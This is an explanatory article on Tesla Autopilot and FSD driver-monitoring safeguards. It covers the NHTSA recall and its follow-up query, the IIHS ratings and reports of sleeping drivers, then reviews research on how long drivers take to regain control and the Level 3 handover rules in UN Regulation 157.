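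In July 2023 NHTSA ordered Tesla to answer questions under oath about a setting in customers' cars that let drivers use Autopilot for extended periods without any prompt to apply force to the wheel. The agency feared that more drivers would try to activate the setting now that the public knew about it (NHTSA, 2023). It asked why Tesla had put the setting in customers' cars, how many cars had it switched on, and whether any of those cars had crashed or nearly crashed. Tesla faced penalties of up to $26,315 a day if it did not answer by 25 August.

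### The recall of December 2023

NHTSA concluded its investigation of Autopilot by criticizing the design as well as the drivers. According to the agency's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), Tesla combined a "weak driver engagement system" with software that did much of the driving and was easy to switch on. Drivers therefore came to trust the system while the car did little to keep them supervising it.

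NHTSA had also compared Tesla with other makers of Level 2 systems and called it an "industry outlier". One difference was that when a driver using Autopilot tried to adjust the car's path, the steering wheel resisted, and a push strong enough to move it switched Autosteer off. Other makers' systems paused lane centring while the driver steered and then resumed it. NHTSA argued that Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking any part in the driving.

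Tesla filed a recall on 12 December 2023 covering 2,031,220 cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States. In its recall report, which NHTSA published, Tesla conceded that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in certain circumstances, but said it disagreed with the agency's analysis and was acting to resolve the investigation. The remedy was a wireless software update, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) breaks down into five parts.

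| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Drivers cancel Autosteer by accident while cruise control stays on | A new option to switch Autopilot on with a single pull of the stalk; with this option, steering against the system cancels both functions |
| Drivers use Autopilot away from motorways | Stricter attention checks when the car approaches traffic lights and stop signs |
| Drivers stop supervising as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring just after activation |
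| Drivers stop supervising later in the trip | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether the cabin camera is available |
| Alerts are small and low on the screen | Larger text, placed higher, on the Model 3 and Model Y |

The first change addresses the crashes in which the car drifted out of its lane with nobody steering, but Tesla left it switched off on the recalled cars. Owners had to find it in a menu, and NHTSA's testers could turn it on or off while driving. After releasing the third change, Tesla adjusted the sensitivity of the extra monitoring and the period over which it ran. That monitoring matters in a case like Delray Beach, where the driver crashed less than ten seconds after switching on Autosteer.

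NHTSA's test centre compared cars with and without the recall update while the cabin camera could not see the driver. It found no difference in when the warnings began.

### The recall query

On 25 April 2024, NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation and opened a second one to examine whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, none with a recorded injury. In nine, the front of the Tesla struck something in its path; in six, the car lost grip; and in five, the driver apparently cancelled Autosteer without noticing.

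Twenty crashes in about four and a half months is fewer than five a month. NHTSA counted 216 crashes of the same three types in the year to August 2023, or about 18 a month. The lower rate is only tentative evidence that the update helped, because the later count was preliminary and the update reached cars gradually over those months. A proper comparison also needs the miles driven on Autopilot with and without the update, which NHTSA asked Tesla to supply week by week.

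By the end of 2025 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, almost 99 per cent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure measures delivery of the software, not whether drivers behave differently. It is unclear whether the query is still open. The chronology Digital Trends published in October 2026 gives the query's opening date but no outcome.

The query also leaves out FSD, the only automatic steering that Tesla now offers on new cars in the United States. NHTSA limited the query to Autopilot and related packages, so a finding that the remedy works would not show whether Tesla keeps FSD drivers attentive.

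### Tesla's present rules, and the question of phones

In 2024, with FSD version 12.4.2, Tesla made the camera its main check on attention, with steering-wheel torque as the fallback. Drivers who watch the road can now leave their hands off the wheel without a reminder, while drivers who look down get a warning even if they are holding it. Drivers whose hands are in their laps are further from the controls if the car swerves, and Lambert's account of the motorway median shows that steering errors can leave them a fraction of a second to react.

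Under the current rules in Tesla's New Zealand manual, the touchscreen displays a warning if the driver repeatedly looks away, and clears it when the driver looks back at the road. The manual doesn't specify how many seconds of looking away trigger the warning. A driver who ignores several audible and visual warnings gets a "strikeout", which disables FSD for the rest of the trip. Five strikeouts suspend both FSD and Autosteer for a week.

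A strikeout lapses after three and a half days if the driver does not receive another in that time. A driver who received one every four days would therefore never be suspended, despite ignoring repeated warnings on about 90 trips a year. The penalty is aimed at people who are often inattentive within a short period, so someone who dozes off once a month will not reach it.

Tesla forbids drivers from using handheld devices with its self-driving features, and the car displays a reminder to pay attention if its camera detects one. But when someone asked Musk in December 2025 whether drivers could text while using FSD, he replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." Digital Trends, which quoted the reply, noted that texting at the wheel is illegal in nearly every US state.

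The two messages are hard to reconcile. A driver reading a text cannot see the first sign of a failure that comes without a warning, and the surrounding traffic does not protect the driver from the car's mistakes. A driver in Fullerton, California, told police in June 2024 that he had been on his phone with the car in "self-drive" mode when it hit a parked police car. An officer moved out of the way in time. Police did not confirm whether Autopilot or FSD was on.

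Tesla presents the trend as an improvement. BASENOR's *Tesla Admits Driver Monitoring Change Was Never Documented*, a blog post by a Tesla accessory seller, describes an official update that improved eye tracking, especially in low light and behind glasses, and was meant to cut unnecessary steering-wheel prompts. Better tracking could well reduce both false alarms and missed lapses. Tesla's release notes do not show how often either occurs, and the post criticizes Tesla for making other monitoring changes without announcing them.

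Tesla's position on responsibility has not changed. The company tells owners that none of the features "replace you as the driver" and that drivers must be ready to act at any time.

### How Tesla's safeguards compared with other makers'

In March 2024 IIHS published ratings of the safeguards in 14 Level 2 systems from nine carmakers. Its engineers tested, mostly on a closed track, whether each car detected when the driver looked down, had no hands on the wheel or was hidden from the camera, and they timed the alerts. According to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024), 11 systems were rated poor, including both of Tesla's, two were marginal and one was acceptable.

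| System | Overall | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Emergency procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate | Acceptable | Marginal | Good | Acceptable |
| GM Super Cruise | Marginal | Poor | Good | Good |
| Ford BlueCruise | Poor | Acceptable | Good | Marginal |
| Tesla Autopilot | Poor | Poor | Poor | Acceptable |
| Tesla FSD Beta | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Acceptable |

For a good score on reminders, a car must begin alerting the driver in two ways, such as by sight and sound, within ten seconds of the driver disengaging. Before 20 seconds, it must add a third kind of alert or begin to slow down. Lexus Teammate alerted the driver after four seconds and began to slow after 16. FSD came close to the standard. Autopilot was one of seven systems that did not alert the driver in two ways at once in the first 15 seconds, during which a car at 70 mph travels about 470 metres.

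IIHS also marked both Tesla systems down for switching off lane centring whenever the driver steers, the same feature NHTSA criticised. Both systems would also pull away after a long stop in traffic even if the driver was looking elsewhere.

The ratings apply to software version 2023.7.10, which predates both the recall and the camera-led checks, so they do not describe the cars Tesla sells now. IIHS expected rapid improvement because at least one maker already did well on each requirement. In January 2026 IIHS still listed only the 2024 results.

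### Whether alerts change behaviour

An alert can bring a driver's attention back, but it can also teach the driver how long a lapse the car allows. The month-long study of borrowed Model 3s by Mueller and colleagues suggests that drivers learn how long they can keep their hands off the wheel. In the first week, most reminders went to drivers who already had a hand on the wheel, so these were false alarms of the kind Cristovao describes. By the fourth week, more than half went to drivers who had let go, most likely because they had learned to wait for the reminder before holding the wheel. Where drivers looked changed less over the month than how they used their hands.

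More insistent warnings may not be enough either. In the Volvo trial by Reagan and colleagues, the group with the most insistent alerts was also the most distracted, although other differences between the groups may explain this. Both studies used software older than Tesla's camera-led checks, and the steering-wheel result may not apply to them. A driver can pass a hands check without looking up, but a gaze check at least requires looking ahead.

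Alerts can come too late to prevent a crash. In NHTSA's crash review, 90 of the 109 hazards with usable data were visible for less than ten seconds. If a driver looked away just as one of them came into view, an alert at the ten-second limit set by IIHS would come after the impact. Even a four-second alert, like the one from Lexus, would leave the driver one to six seconds to respond to a hazard visible for five to ten seconds. To stop in time from 70 mph, the driver has to start braking while the hazard is still about 2.3 seconds away at that speed. Alerts therefore rarely save a driver from a particular hazard, and protect drivers mainly by making them look away less often and for shorter periods.

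Tesla has the data that could show whether this works. In its May 2024 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for the date of every strike, strikeout and suspension for each car, and for weekly counts of the reminders to hold the wheel. If strikes per mile fall after a driver's first suspension and stay low, the penalty has probably changed that driver's habits. If reminders become more frequent as owners gain experience, the owners are probably doing what Mueller's drivers did.

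### Drivers who fall asleep

In 2026 NBC News collected 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of a moving Tesla, 17 of which were posted that year. *43 водителя Tesla засняли спящими за рулём с включенным автопилотом* (2026), a Russian summary of NBC's report, adds that NBC found 13 drivers in California whom the authorities had fined for similar conduct. One Californian owner admitted to sleeping while FSD drove, explaining that the system had improved. This is an extreme case of the complacency one would expect from Bainbridge's argument.

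Like the filmed failures at railway crossings, the videos prove that the behaviour happens but don't show how common it is. They are also weak evidence about any particular system. Carscoops reported on three clips that circulated within a few weeks and could not tell whether FSD, Autopilot or neither was running. Some owners also deliberately defeat the checks, and Tesla punishes them by disabling the features, possibly permanently. A video of a sleeping driver may therefore show a check that failed or one that the owner had defeated.

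Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, wrote to Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy about NBC's findings on 9 September 2026. He asked whether the videos indicate a systemic fault, how well the cabin camera works when its view is poor, and what findings would lead NHTSA to seek a recall, according to his office's *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026). He set a deadline of 30 September. Tesla, the department and NHTSA did not immediately comment, CNA reported, and Digital Trends mentioned no reply when it described the letter in October.

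Krishnamoorthi also objected to a message Tesla introduced in software update 2025.32.3, "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD". He accepted that a car might suggest FSD to an alert driver who briefly drifts out of lane. But drowsy drivers are less able to supervise, and he thought the message encourages them to rely on a system that needs supervision. Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos* argued that the car should pull over instead.

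The message has some merit, because a tired person who is going to drive on anyway may be safer if the software holds the lane than without it. That depends on how often FSD makes an error that the drowsy driver misses, and Tesla has not published that figure. Advising the driver to stop and rest would avoid the problem.

The most serious recent case happened on the night of 13 October 2026 on Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California. Highway patrol officers had closed four lanes with flares and cones while they investigated an earlier fatal crash. A Tesla drove into the closure at motorway speed and hit a patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside, according to CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield*. Police1's *Dashcam* reported that the patrol car's emergency lights were on. The driver told investigators that he had been asleep and the car was in Full Self-Driving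 mode.

The driver's statement is the main evidence that FSD was on. He had a reason to blame the software after hitting a police car, although he gained little by admitting that he was asleep. About a week after the crash, investigators had not independently confirmed his claim, and the highway patrol had not released the model or the software version. The car's logs could show whether FSD was on.

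If his account is accurate, the software failed to respond to a closed road, and nothing woke the driver or stopped the car in time. The second failure could have happened even if the monitoring was working. IIHS allows a system up to 35 seconds after the driver disengages before it must begin to slow the car, and at 65 mph (105 km/h) a car covers about a kilometre in that time. If the driver fell asleep within the last kilometre before the cones, the car could have reached them before a system that met that standard began to brake. If he had been asleep for several minutes, the monitoring failed as well. The logs should show which it was.

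## How long does a driver need to take control back?

Driver monitoring can at best make sure that the driver is looking at the road when the car makes a mistake. The driver still has to notice the mistake and correct it, and published estimates of how long that takes range from under one second to about 40 seconds. Drivers differ a good deal, but most of this range arises because researchers stop timing at different points, and because some studies put drivers in an emergency while others give them a non-urgent request to take over.

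### The stages of a takeover

A driver on a motorway is reading a message on a phone while the car steers, and a chime sounds. The driver has to notice it, look up, put the phone down, and get a hand to the wheel and a foot to the brake. The driver also has to work out what is wrong, perhaps a closed lane or a stopped lorry, and decide whether to brake or steer. After the driver brakes or steers, the car may wander in its lane until the driver has settled back into driving. The stages overlap, because a driver can think about the scene while reaching for the wheel. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) lists much the same stages but ends with the first steering or braking input, which is where researchers most often stop timing.

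Christian Gold and Klaus Bengler timed the early stages of a takeover, giving drivers either five or seven seconds between the takeover request and the hazard. With five seconds, drivers looked at the road after 0.7 seconds on average and had their hands on the wheel after 1.5. With seven, they took 0.9 and 1.8 seconds. An earlier motion-simulator study, *Take over!* (Gold, Dambock and colleagues, 2013), compared two such warning times with manual driving. Its drivers made their first deliberate input after 2.10 seconds with the shorter warning and 2.89 with the longer one, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles. If the two sets of figures are comparable, drivers given two more seconds took about 0.8 seconds longer to act, and most of that extra time came after their hands had reached the wheel.

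These same stages take much longer when researchers measure how long nearly everybody needs. In another simulator test, with 60 people aged 20 to 76, 90 per cent of highly distracted drivers had looked at the road after three to four seconds, had their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals after six to seven, and had switched the automation off after seven to eight.

The international standard for these terms ends takeover time at "the start of manual driving", and Liang and colleagues found that researchers interpret this in two ways. Some measure to the first physical sign of readiness, such as a hand on the wheel or a button press. Others measure to the first deliberate input, which they commonly define as turning the steering wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10 per cent of its travel. Neither measurement depends on whether the input was the right one,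 so a driver who swerves into a lorry after 1.5 seconds has a shorter takeover time than one who brakes safely after 2.5 seconds.

Takeover times are longest when researchers measure until the car is steady. Natasha Merat and colleagues at the University of Leeds reported in 2014 that drivers in a simulator needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane after the automation switched off, whether it switched off at regular intervals or in response to drivers looking away. The drivers were in control during that time, so this is not how long they would need to avoid a crash. But drivers steer less precisely than usual during those seconds, when they may have to pass between a barrier and a line of traffic.

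Part of the difficulty is adjusting to how the car steers. Stanford Bio-X describes an experiment in which researchers changed how far the car turned for a given movement of the steering wheel. Drivers steered differently and performed worse even though they knew about the change. When the researchers restored the original setting, the drivers had to adjust again and turned the wheel too little to complete a lane change. Something similar could affect a person who last steered at 50 km/h in town and takes over at 118 km/h on a motorway, where the same movement of the wheel has a much larger effect.

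### What 129 studies found

Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Because most experiments tested several conditions, they yielded 520 average takeover times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds.

The fastest and slowest takeover times come from very different tasks. In one of the fastest experiments, which was close to a pure reaction test, people had to brake when a conspicuous red stop sign appeared, and took 0.87 seconds on average. In the slowest, the car began a 60-second countdown and drivers took over when they were ready, after 19.8 seconds on average, so the result mainly reflects when they chose to act.

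The review by Liang and colleagues repeats the range and mean from Zhang and colleagues and adds no new measurements, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence for the mean of 2.72 seconds. The review also describes the 520 figures as takeover cases, but each is the average for a group of people.

Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within individual experiments, where the participants, equipment and instructions were alike, to isolate what makes takeovers faster or slower. Four of the comparisons below are based on five or fewer studies.

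| Condition compared | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 seconds longer |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand (few studies) | 1.19 seconds longer |
| Traffic around the car (few studies) | 0.49 seconds longer |
| Looking at something without holding it | 0.29 seconds longer |
| Being able to anticipate the request (few studies) | 0.54 seconds shorter |
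| A takeover request instead of none | 0.58 seconds shorter |
| The second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second shorter |
| A request by sound instead of a visual one only (few studies) | 1.41 seconds shorter |

Occupied hands delay takeover much more than occupied eyes. *Overall Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities’ Characteristics on Takeover Performance* (Shi and Bengler, 2022) reports a similar result from a separate set of comparisons, all at Level 3. Having to put something down lengthened takeover by about 0.6 of a standard deviation, and having to look at something by about 0.3. At 118 km/h, the speed Lambert had set before his swerve in 2023, a car travels another 44 metres in the extra 1.33 seconds for a handheld device. Musk did not mention this delay when he replied that drivers may text in some traffic.

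Drivers given more time take longer to take back control, more because they choose to than because they can't act faster. Zhang and colleagues draw on older research about braking in ordinary cars, which separated drivers' ability to act quickly from their motivation to do so. A driver with 15 seconds may check the mirrors and adjust the seat before touching the wheel. An earlier review of 25 studies by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found the same pattern. Drivers took an average of 1.14 seconds when experimenters allowed three, 2.05 when they allowed four, 2.69 when they allowed six and 3.04 when they allowed seven.

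Older drivers were not clearly slower to take over, although the experiments compared groups with average ages as far apart as 20 and 70. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers make up for slower reactions with caution, and may take over promptly even when they don't have to.

Tesla's systems are partial automation, which accounted for only 62 of the 520 averages. The mean of those 62 was 2.14 seconds, compared with 2.80 for higher levels of automation, where drivers could look away. The gap remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for differences in urgency, alarms and side tasks. They estimated that, in an urgent situation with an audible request, drivers would take control in 1.62 seconds with partial automation and 2.15 seconds with higher levels.

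Even the published averages for partial automation may be too long for a driver who follows Tesla's manual, because Zhang and colleagues left out experiments that required a hand on the wheel. A driver who is already holding the wheel skips one of the stages of taking control and can also feel the car begin to turn.

Researchers in Athens later pooled 51 studies and agreed that takeover requests shorten takeover times, but estimated a much larger effect, of 64.7 per cent. They also found that drivers took over faster in heavier traffic, which they attributed to greater alertness, whereas Zhang and colleagues had found them slower. Both explanations are plausible, since traffic keeps drivers alert but also gives them more to check before they steer. The disagreement suggests that pooled averages depend on which experiments are included.

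### Fast takeovers and good takeovers

Drivers in the experiment by Gold and colleagues acted sooner when they had five seconds to take control instead of seven, but they drove worse. With less time, they braked or steered before they had taken in the traffic around them. Liang and colleagues reported that drivers had a poor grasp of their surroundings even with seven seconds.

The Athens group found the same trade-off across its 51 studies. Shorter takeover times went with harder braking, sharper steering, more wandering in the lane and a moderate increase in crashes. Emergencies produce both quick takeovers and crashes; the quick takeover does not cause the crash. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues advise designers not to treat a short takeover time as a goal in itself.

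Shi and Bengler criticize many experiments for reporting reaction times without systematically measuring how well people drove afterwards. In one group of 36 simulator studies, only eight reported a crash rate.

Liang and colleagues divide the time budget into the takeover time, which ends at the driver's first input, and a buffer for completing the manoeuvre. They estimated the buffer by taking the budgets recommended in ten studies and subtracting the takeover times measured there. The takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer 6.00 seconds, so the first input came less than a third of the way through the time that researchers thought drivers needed. The buffer is a rough estimate, because researchers usually recommended one of the budgets they had tested. For example, one team tested only a ten-second budget and recommended it.

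Giving drivers more time to take control helps only if they start using it. *The Impact of Transition Window Duration on Nominal Transitions of Control* reports that how soon drivers first looked at the road and first put a hand on the wheel predicted whether they would succeed, however long the window was. To succeed, drivers had to begin within a few seconds, even when they had longer.

On real roads, danger often peaks after the driver has acted. Wang and Zhou measured this in clips of everyday takeovers using time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. Where the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead at that moment, the conflict took a median of 2.1 seconds to resolve, and in about a quarter of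 cases it took more than five.

Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers by hand. In 323 of them, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path. Many of these drivers began to act in time to avoid a crash, but the time to collision after takeover fell below two seconds in 40 per cent of these cases. Half the drivers braked at more than 3.3 metres per second squared, and 17 per cent at more than 5, which approaches the force of an emergency stop.

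### Takeovers without any hurry

Eriksson and Stanton, engineers at the University of Southampton, ran an experiment on non-emergency handovers. According to Digital Trends, 26 people aged 20 to 52 drove 18.6 miles on a simulated motorway at 70 mph (113 km/h) in moderate traffic. At random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds, the car prompted them to switch between manual and automated driving, which they did by touching two buttons on a tablet in the centre console.

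Autoblog (2017) reports that drivers took a median of 4.56 seconds to take back control when they were only watching the road and 6.06 seconds when they were also reading. The fastest driver took about two seconds and the slowest almost 26. The slowest had been only watching the road, so a slow takeover doesn't prove that a driver was distracted when there is no hurry. That driver may have finished overtaking first or seen no reason to rush.

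These medians are about twice the average in the 129 studies, and much of the difference comes from the study design. Nobody was in danger, and finding two buttons on a tablet takes longer than pressing a pedal. The figures should therefore not be used to estimate how long a driver needs to brake for a fire engine. Conversely, Eriksson and Stanton warned against planning ordinary handovers around times measured in emergencies, because most people would be rushed (Claims Journal, 2017). They also advise designers to cater for the whole range of drivers rather than the average one (University of Southampton, *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety*, 2017).

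### Where "five to eight seconds" comes from

After his crash, Krikorian cited a figure of five to eight seconds. That figure is common in writing about automated cars and probably comes from a Stanford University experiment published in 2015.

The Stanford researchers put 27 people, most of them students, into a simulator that drove itself for ten minutes. Then a voice announced "Emergency, automation off" and the car immediately handed over control at 45 mph (72 km/h), ahead of a curve where roadworks had closed a lane. The handover came two, five or eight seconds before the roadworks, with nine people in each group. Three people in the two-second group failed to stay in the open lane. One left the road, one drove into the oncoming lanes and one hit an excavator. Everyone in the five- and eight-second groups got through.

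The researchers chose the time budgets of two, five and eight seconds in advance. They did not report how long drivers took to steer or brake, because they thought that measure unsuitable for their set-up. They recommended giving drivers more than two seconds and called five sufficient, though not necessarily the minimum. They did not test any time budgets between two and five seconds.

*Taking back control of an autonomous car takes five to eight seconds*, a post on the blog of the design consultancy Experientia, presents the two time budgets that had worked as a measurement of how long drivers take. It also gives five to eight seconds as "generally the norm". The post quotes the researchers at length, so a careful reader could still have worked out the study's design. In the quoted passage, the researchers write that "few drivers" in the two-second group coped safely, although by their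 own count six of the nine stayed in the lane.

The groups were also small. Nine successes out of nine are consistent with a true failure rate as high as 28 per cent, so the experiment cannot establish that five seconds is safe. None of the drivers were distracted, and the car gave a spoken alarm. The experiment does provide evidence that two seconds is too short for many people, even when they are watching and the car tells them to act.

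Other teams have recommended similar warning times. Insurance Journal (2016) reports a simulator study at 70 mph whose researchers advised warning drivers at least six seconds before a hazard. Drivers who spotted the danger sooner had more time to judge how to respond. An early review of 11 studies concluded that less than seven seconds was not enough for a fully distracted driver, and a later review of 17 settled on ten. These figures are estimates of how early a car should warn the driver, not measurements of how long people take to act, so "five to eight seconds" and the 2.72-second average can both be right.

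### Why the average misleads

The slowest takeovers cause crashes, so a safe design has to leave enough time for nearly every driver on nearly every occasion. The average takeover time is little help in working out how much time that is unless the spread is also known.

Across 397 conditions, Zhang and colleagues found that the average takeover time and the spread around it rise together (a correlation of 0.82), so conditions that slow the typical driver tend to slow the slowest drivers by more. In one experiment tabulated by Liang and colleagues, the situation was urgent and the car used vibration and a visual signal to alert people who were watching a video. They took 1.88 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.80. In another, older people who were reading, with no urgency, took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84.

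Most takeover times are short, but a few are much longer. If the times in both groups follow a log-normal curve, which is often used to describe data with that shape, the slowest one in a hundred drivers would need about 4.5 seconds in the video group and 10.3 seconds in the reading group. That is a difference of almost six seconds, compared with two and a half seconds between the averages.

No single experiment can confirm such tails, because many involve only about 20 people. The published averages also omit some of the worst cases. Zhang and colleagues note that experimenters excluded drivers who had not reacted when the simulated car hit the obstacle, since they had no takeover time. If nine drivers respond after two seconds and the tenth never does, the reported average is two seconds. Zhang and colleagues add that crashes may come from extreme cases, such as a sleeping driver, and they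 decline to derive a safe time budget from their data.

### Why a simulator alarm is a poor guide to silent failures

Only 34 of the 520 averages came from conditions without a takeover request, a signal from the car telling the driver to take control. Within the same experiment, drivers who got a request were 0.58 seconds faster than those who did not. The 34 averages without a request have a lower mean than the others, 2.40 seconds against 2.75, but this comparison is unfair because most experiments without a request tested partial automation, where drivers had to watch the road.

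The two meta-analyses give rough estimates of takeover time after a silent failure. Adding 0.58 seconds to the overall average gives about 3.3 seconds. The Athens estimate that requests shorten takeover by 64.7 per cent gives 7.7 seconds, if taken at face value. Neither figure is a reliable prediction, and the gap between them suggests how little is known about silent failures, the case that matters most for Tesla drivers.

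Even the 7.7-second figure applies only if the driver recognises the problem. In tests without an alarm, experimenters usually start timing when a hazard comes into view, such as a car ahead braking hard, but a real silent failure may have no such moment. In the test-track experiments by Victor and colleagues, some drivers looked at the obstacle and still hit it. They had no takeover time, so an average would have covered only the other drivers and looked reassuring.

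Volunteers in a laboratory also know that something is likely to happen. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people were tested in several conditions, and drivers were a second faster the second time they took over. A Tesla owner may go months between serious errors. Marieke Martens, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, told Insurance Journal that drivers whose hands and feet are off the controls have to understand what the car can and cannot do, even if they are watching the road.

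Simulator experiments may also overstate takeover times, because nobody gets hurt in a simulator and people may respond less urgently than they would on a road. Liang and colleagues cite records of 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers, with averages ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds by manufacturer. They calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds, well under half the figure from the experiments. But these drivers were probably professional testers, who expect failures and watch for them, so the gap may be due more to vigilance than to real danger.

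Recordings of ordinary drivers lack a starting point for measuring how long a driver needs to take control back. Wang and Zhou could see when a driver first braked or steered, typically 0.08 seconds before the system switched off, but they had no alarm to count from, and a recording does not show when the driver first noticed something. They also found possible silent failures. In 97 of the 323 rapid approaches, a vehicle plainly visible on the video was missing from the car's data, appeared there late or did not match the data. The recordings don't show which part of the system was at fault.

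### What the times mean on the road

At 118 km/h, a car travels 32.8 metres every second. The table shows the main results as the distance the car travels before the driver completes each step.

| Step | Time | Distance at 118 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| First look at the road after an urgent request, average | 0.7–0.9 s | 23–30 m |
| Hands on the wheel in the same test, average | 1.5–1.8 s | 49–59 m |
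| First steering or braking, partial automation, average | 2.14 s | 70 m |
| First steering or braking, all 520 conditions, average | 2.72 s | 89 m |
| Unhurried takeover by tablet, median | 4.56 s | 149 m |
| The same while reading, median | 6.06 s | 199 m |
| Steady position in the lane | 35–40 s | 1.1–1.3 km |

A driver who has to stop needs more room than this. With the braking assumed in the roadworks example, a car at 118 km/h takes about 78 metres to stop. A driver with the average takeover time travels about 89 metres before braking, so the total distance is 167 metres.

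NHTSA's review of Autopilot crashes recorded how long the hazard was visible in 109 frontal collisions. At 70 mph, braking adds 2.3 seconds to the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, so a hazard must be visible for about five seconds for an average driver to stop. It was visible for at least that long in 59 of the crashes. In the other 50, an average driver going 70 mph could have slowed down or steered around the obstacle, but could not have stopped. If the driver took 4.56 seconds to take over, as people did when nothing was urgent, the hazard would have had to be visible for almost seven seconds.

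The fatal crashes also differ in whether the driver had enough time to take control. At Williston, the driver had at least four seconds, which was ample by the standard of the experiments. At Delray Beach, the driver had at most 1.8 seconds, less than drivers took on average even with partial automation. An average driver there would have had to obey the speed limit as well as watch the road to take control in time.

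Swerves leave far less time. A centred car that drifts sideways at 1.5 metres per second covers the metre or so to the lane line in about 0.7 seconds, roughly the fastest group average in all 129 studies (0.69 seconds). The driver has less time than that, because the car keeps moving sideways while the driver turns it back. If the driver corrects firmly, at 4 metres per second squared, the car drifts another 0.28 metres, so the driver has to start within 0.5 seconds to keep it inside the line. If the driver starts later, the car crosses the line, which is harmless only if nothing is in the way.

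Lambert had his hands on the wheel when his car veered towards the median, but drivers who watch the road can now let go without a reminder. Gold and Bengler tested distracted drivers, who needed 1.5 seconds to get their hands to the wheel. An attentive driver would probably be quicker, but in 1.5 seconds a car drifting sideways at 1.5 metres per second moves 2.25 metres, far enough to put more than half of it in the next lane.

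## Would a system that gives notice before handing over be safer?

A driver with half a second to correct a swerve has no time to look up from a phone first. Level 3, or conditional automation, lets the driver look away and makes the car responsible for catching such errors. The car must warn the driver before handing back control, and must handle anything it gives no warning of. The manufacturer therefore has to build a car that can detect when a situation is beyond its abilities, which is harder than building one that usually drives well.

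### What UN Regulation 157 requires

The United Nations adopted the first international rules for Level 3 cars in 2020. The amended text, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), applies to systems that keep a car in its lane on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. Systems were originally limited to 60 km/h (37 mph). Since January 2023 a system may drive at up to 130 km/h (81 mph), but it may exceed 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes by itself to reach a safer place to stop.

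The regulation's term for a takeover request is *transition demand*. If the driver does not respond, events follow a set order:

| Time since the request began | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Show a visual signal and add a sound or vibration; stop any film or game on its own screens; keep driving |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Step up the warning and include something the driver can feel |
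| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begin a fallback stop, with the hazard lights on |
| At standstill | Switch the system off and keep it off until the driver restarts the car |

During the fallback stop the car should brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared, a little over half the rate assumed for the hard stop in the roadworks example. If the car or the system has a severe failure, the stop may begin at once.

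Drivers can answer a takeover request by holding the wheel and looking at the road, and the rules require the car to confirm that they are looking. A light knock on the wheel does not count. After the takeover, the car may not switch to a lesser automatic mode such as cruise control. This prohibits the state that preceded many Autopilot crashes, in which cruise control stayed on after the driver had accidentally cancelled automatic steering.

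Drivers may look away, but they must remain available to take over. The car must detect at least two signs of availability, such as blinking, head movement or use of the controls, within any 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver, and after 15 seconds of warning it must issue a takeover request. If a driver falls asleep and each step runs to its limit, about 55 seconds could pass before the car begins to brake. That is longer than the 35 seconds IIHS allows a Level 2 system, but a Level 3 car should be able to drive safely throughout.

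The car must also store a record of its exchanges with the driver. This record would help settle disputes like the one between Musk and the Cybertruck driver over who was in control.

### When the car cannot see ten seconds ahead

The car must wait at least ten seconds before it starts a fallback stop, but this does not guarantee the driver ten seconds before a hazard. How much notice the driver gets depends on whether the car can predict that its operating conditions will end.

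Some handovers are predictable, such as the one at the motorway exit on the driver's route. The car must then ask the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop before that point if nobody responds. The table shows the minimum distance needed if the car waits ten seconds at a steady speed and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared.

| Speed | Distance in ten seconds | Distance to stop | Total |
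|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 87 m | 351 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

For roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a lorry, the car only has to make the request when it detects the problem. A car at 130 km/h whose sensors recognise an obstacle 250 metres away can give less than seven seconds' notice. The regulation compensates by requiring the car to keep driving while it waits, and to stop by itself behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane. In the roadworks example, a Level 3 car at 108 km/h that detected the barrier at 215 metres would need about 112 metres to stop, so it could wait more than three seconds for the driver and still stop in time.

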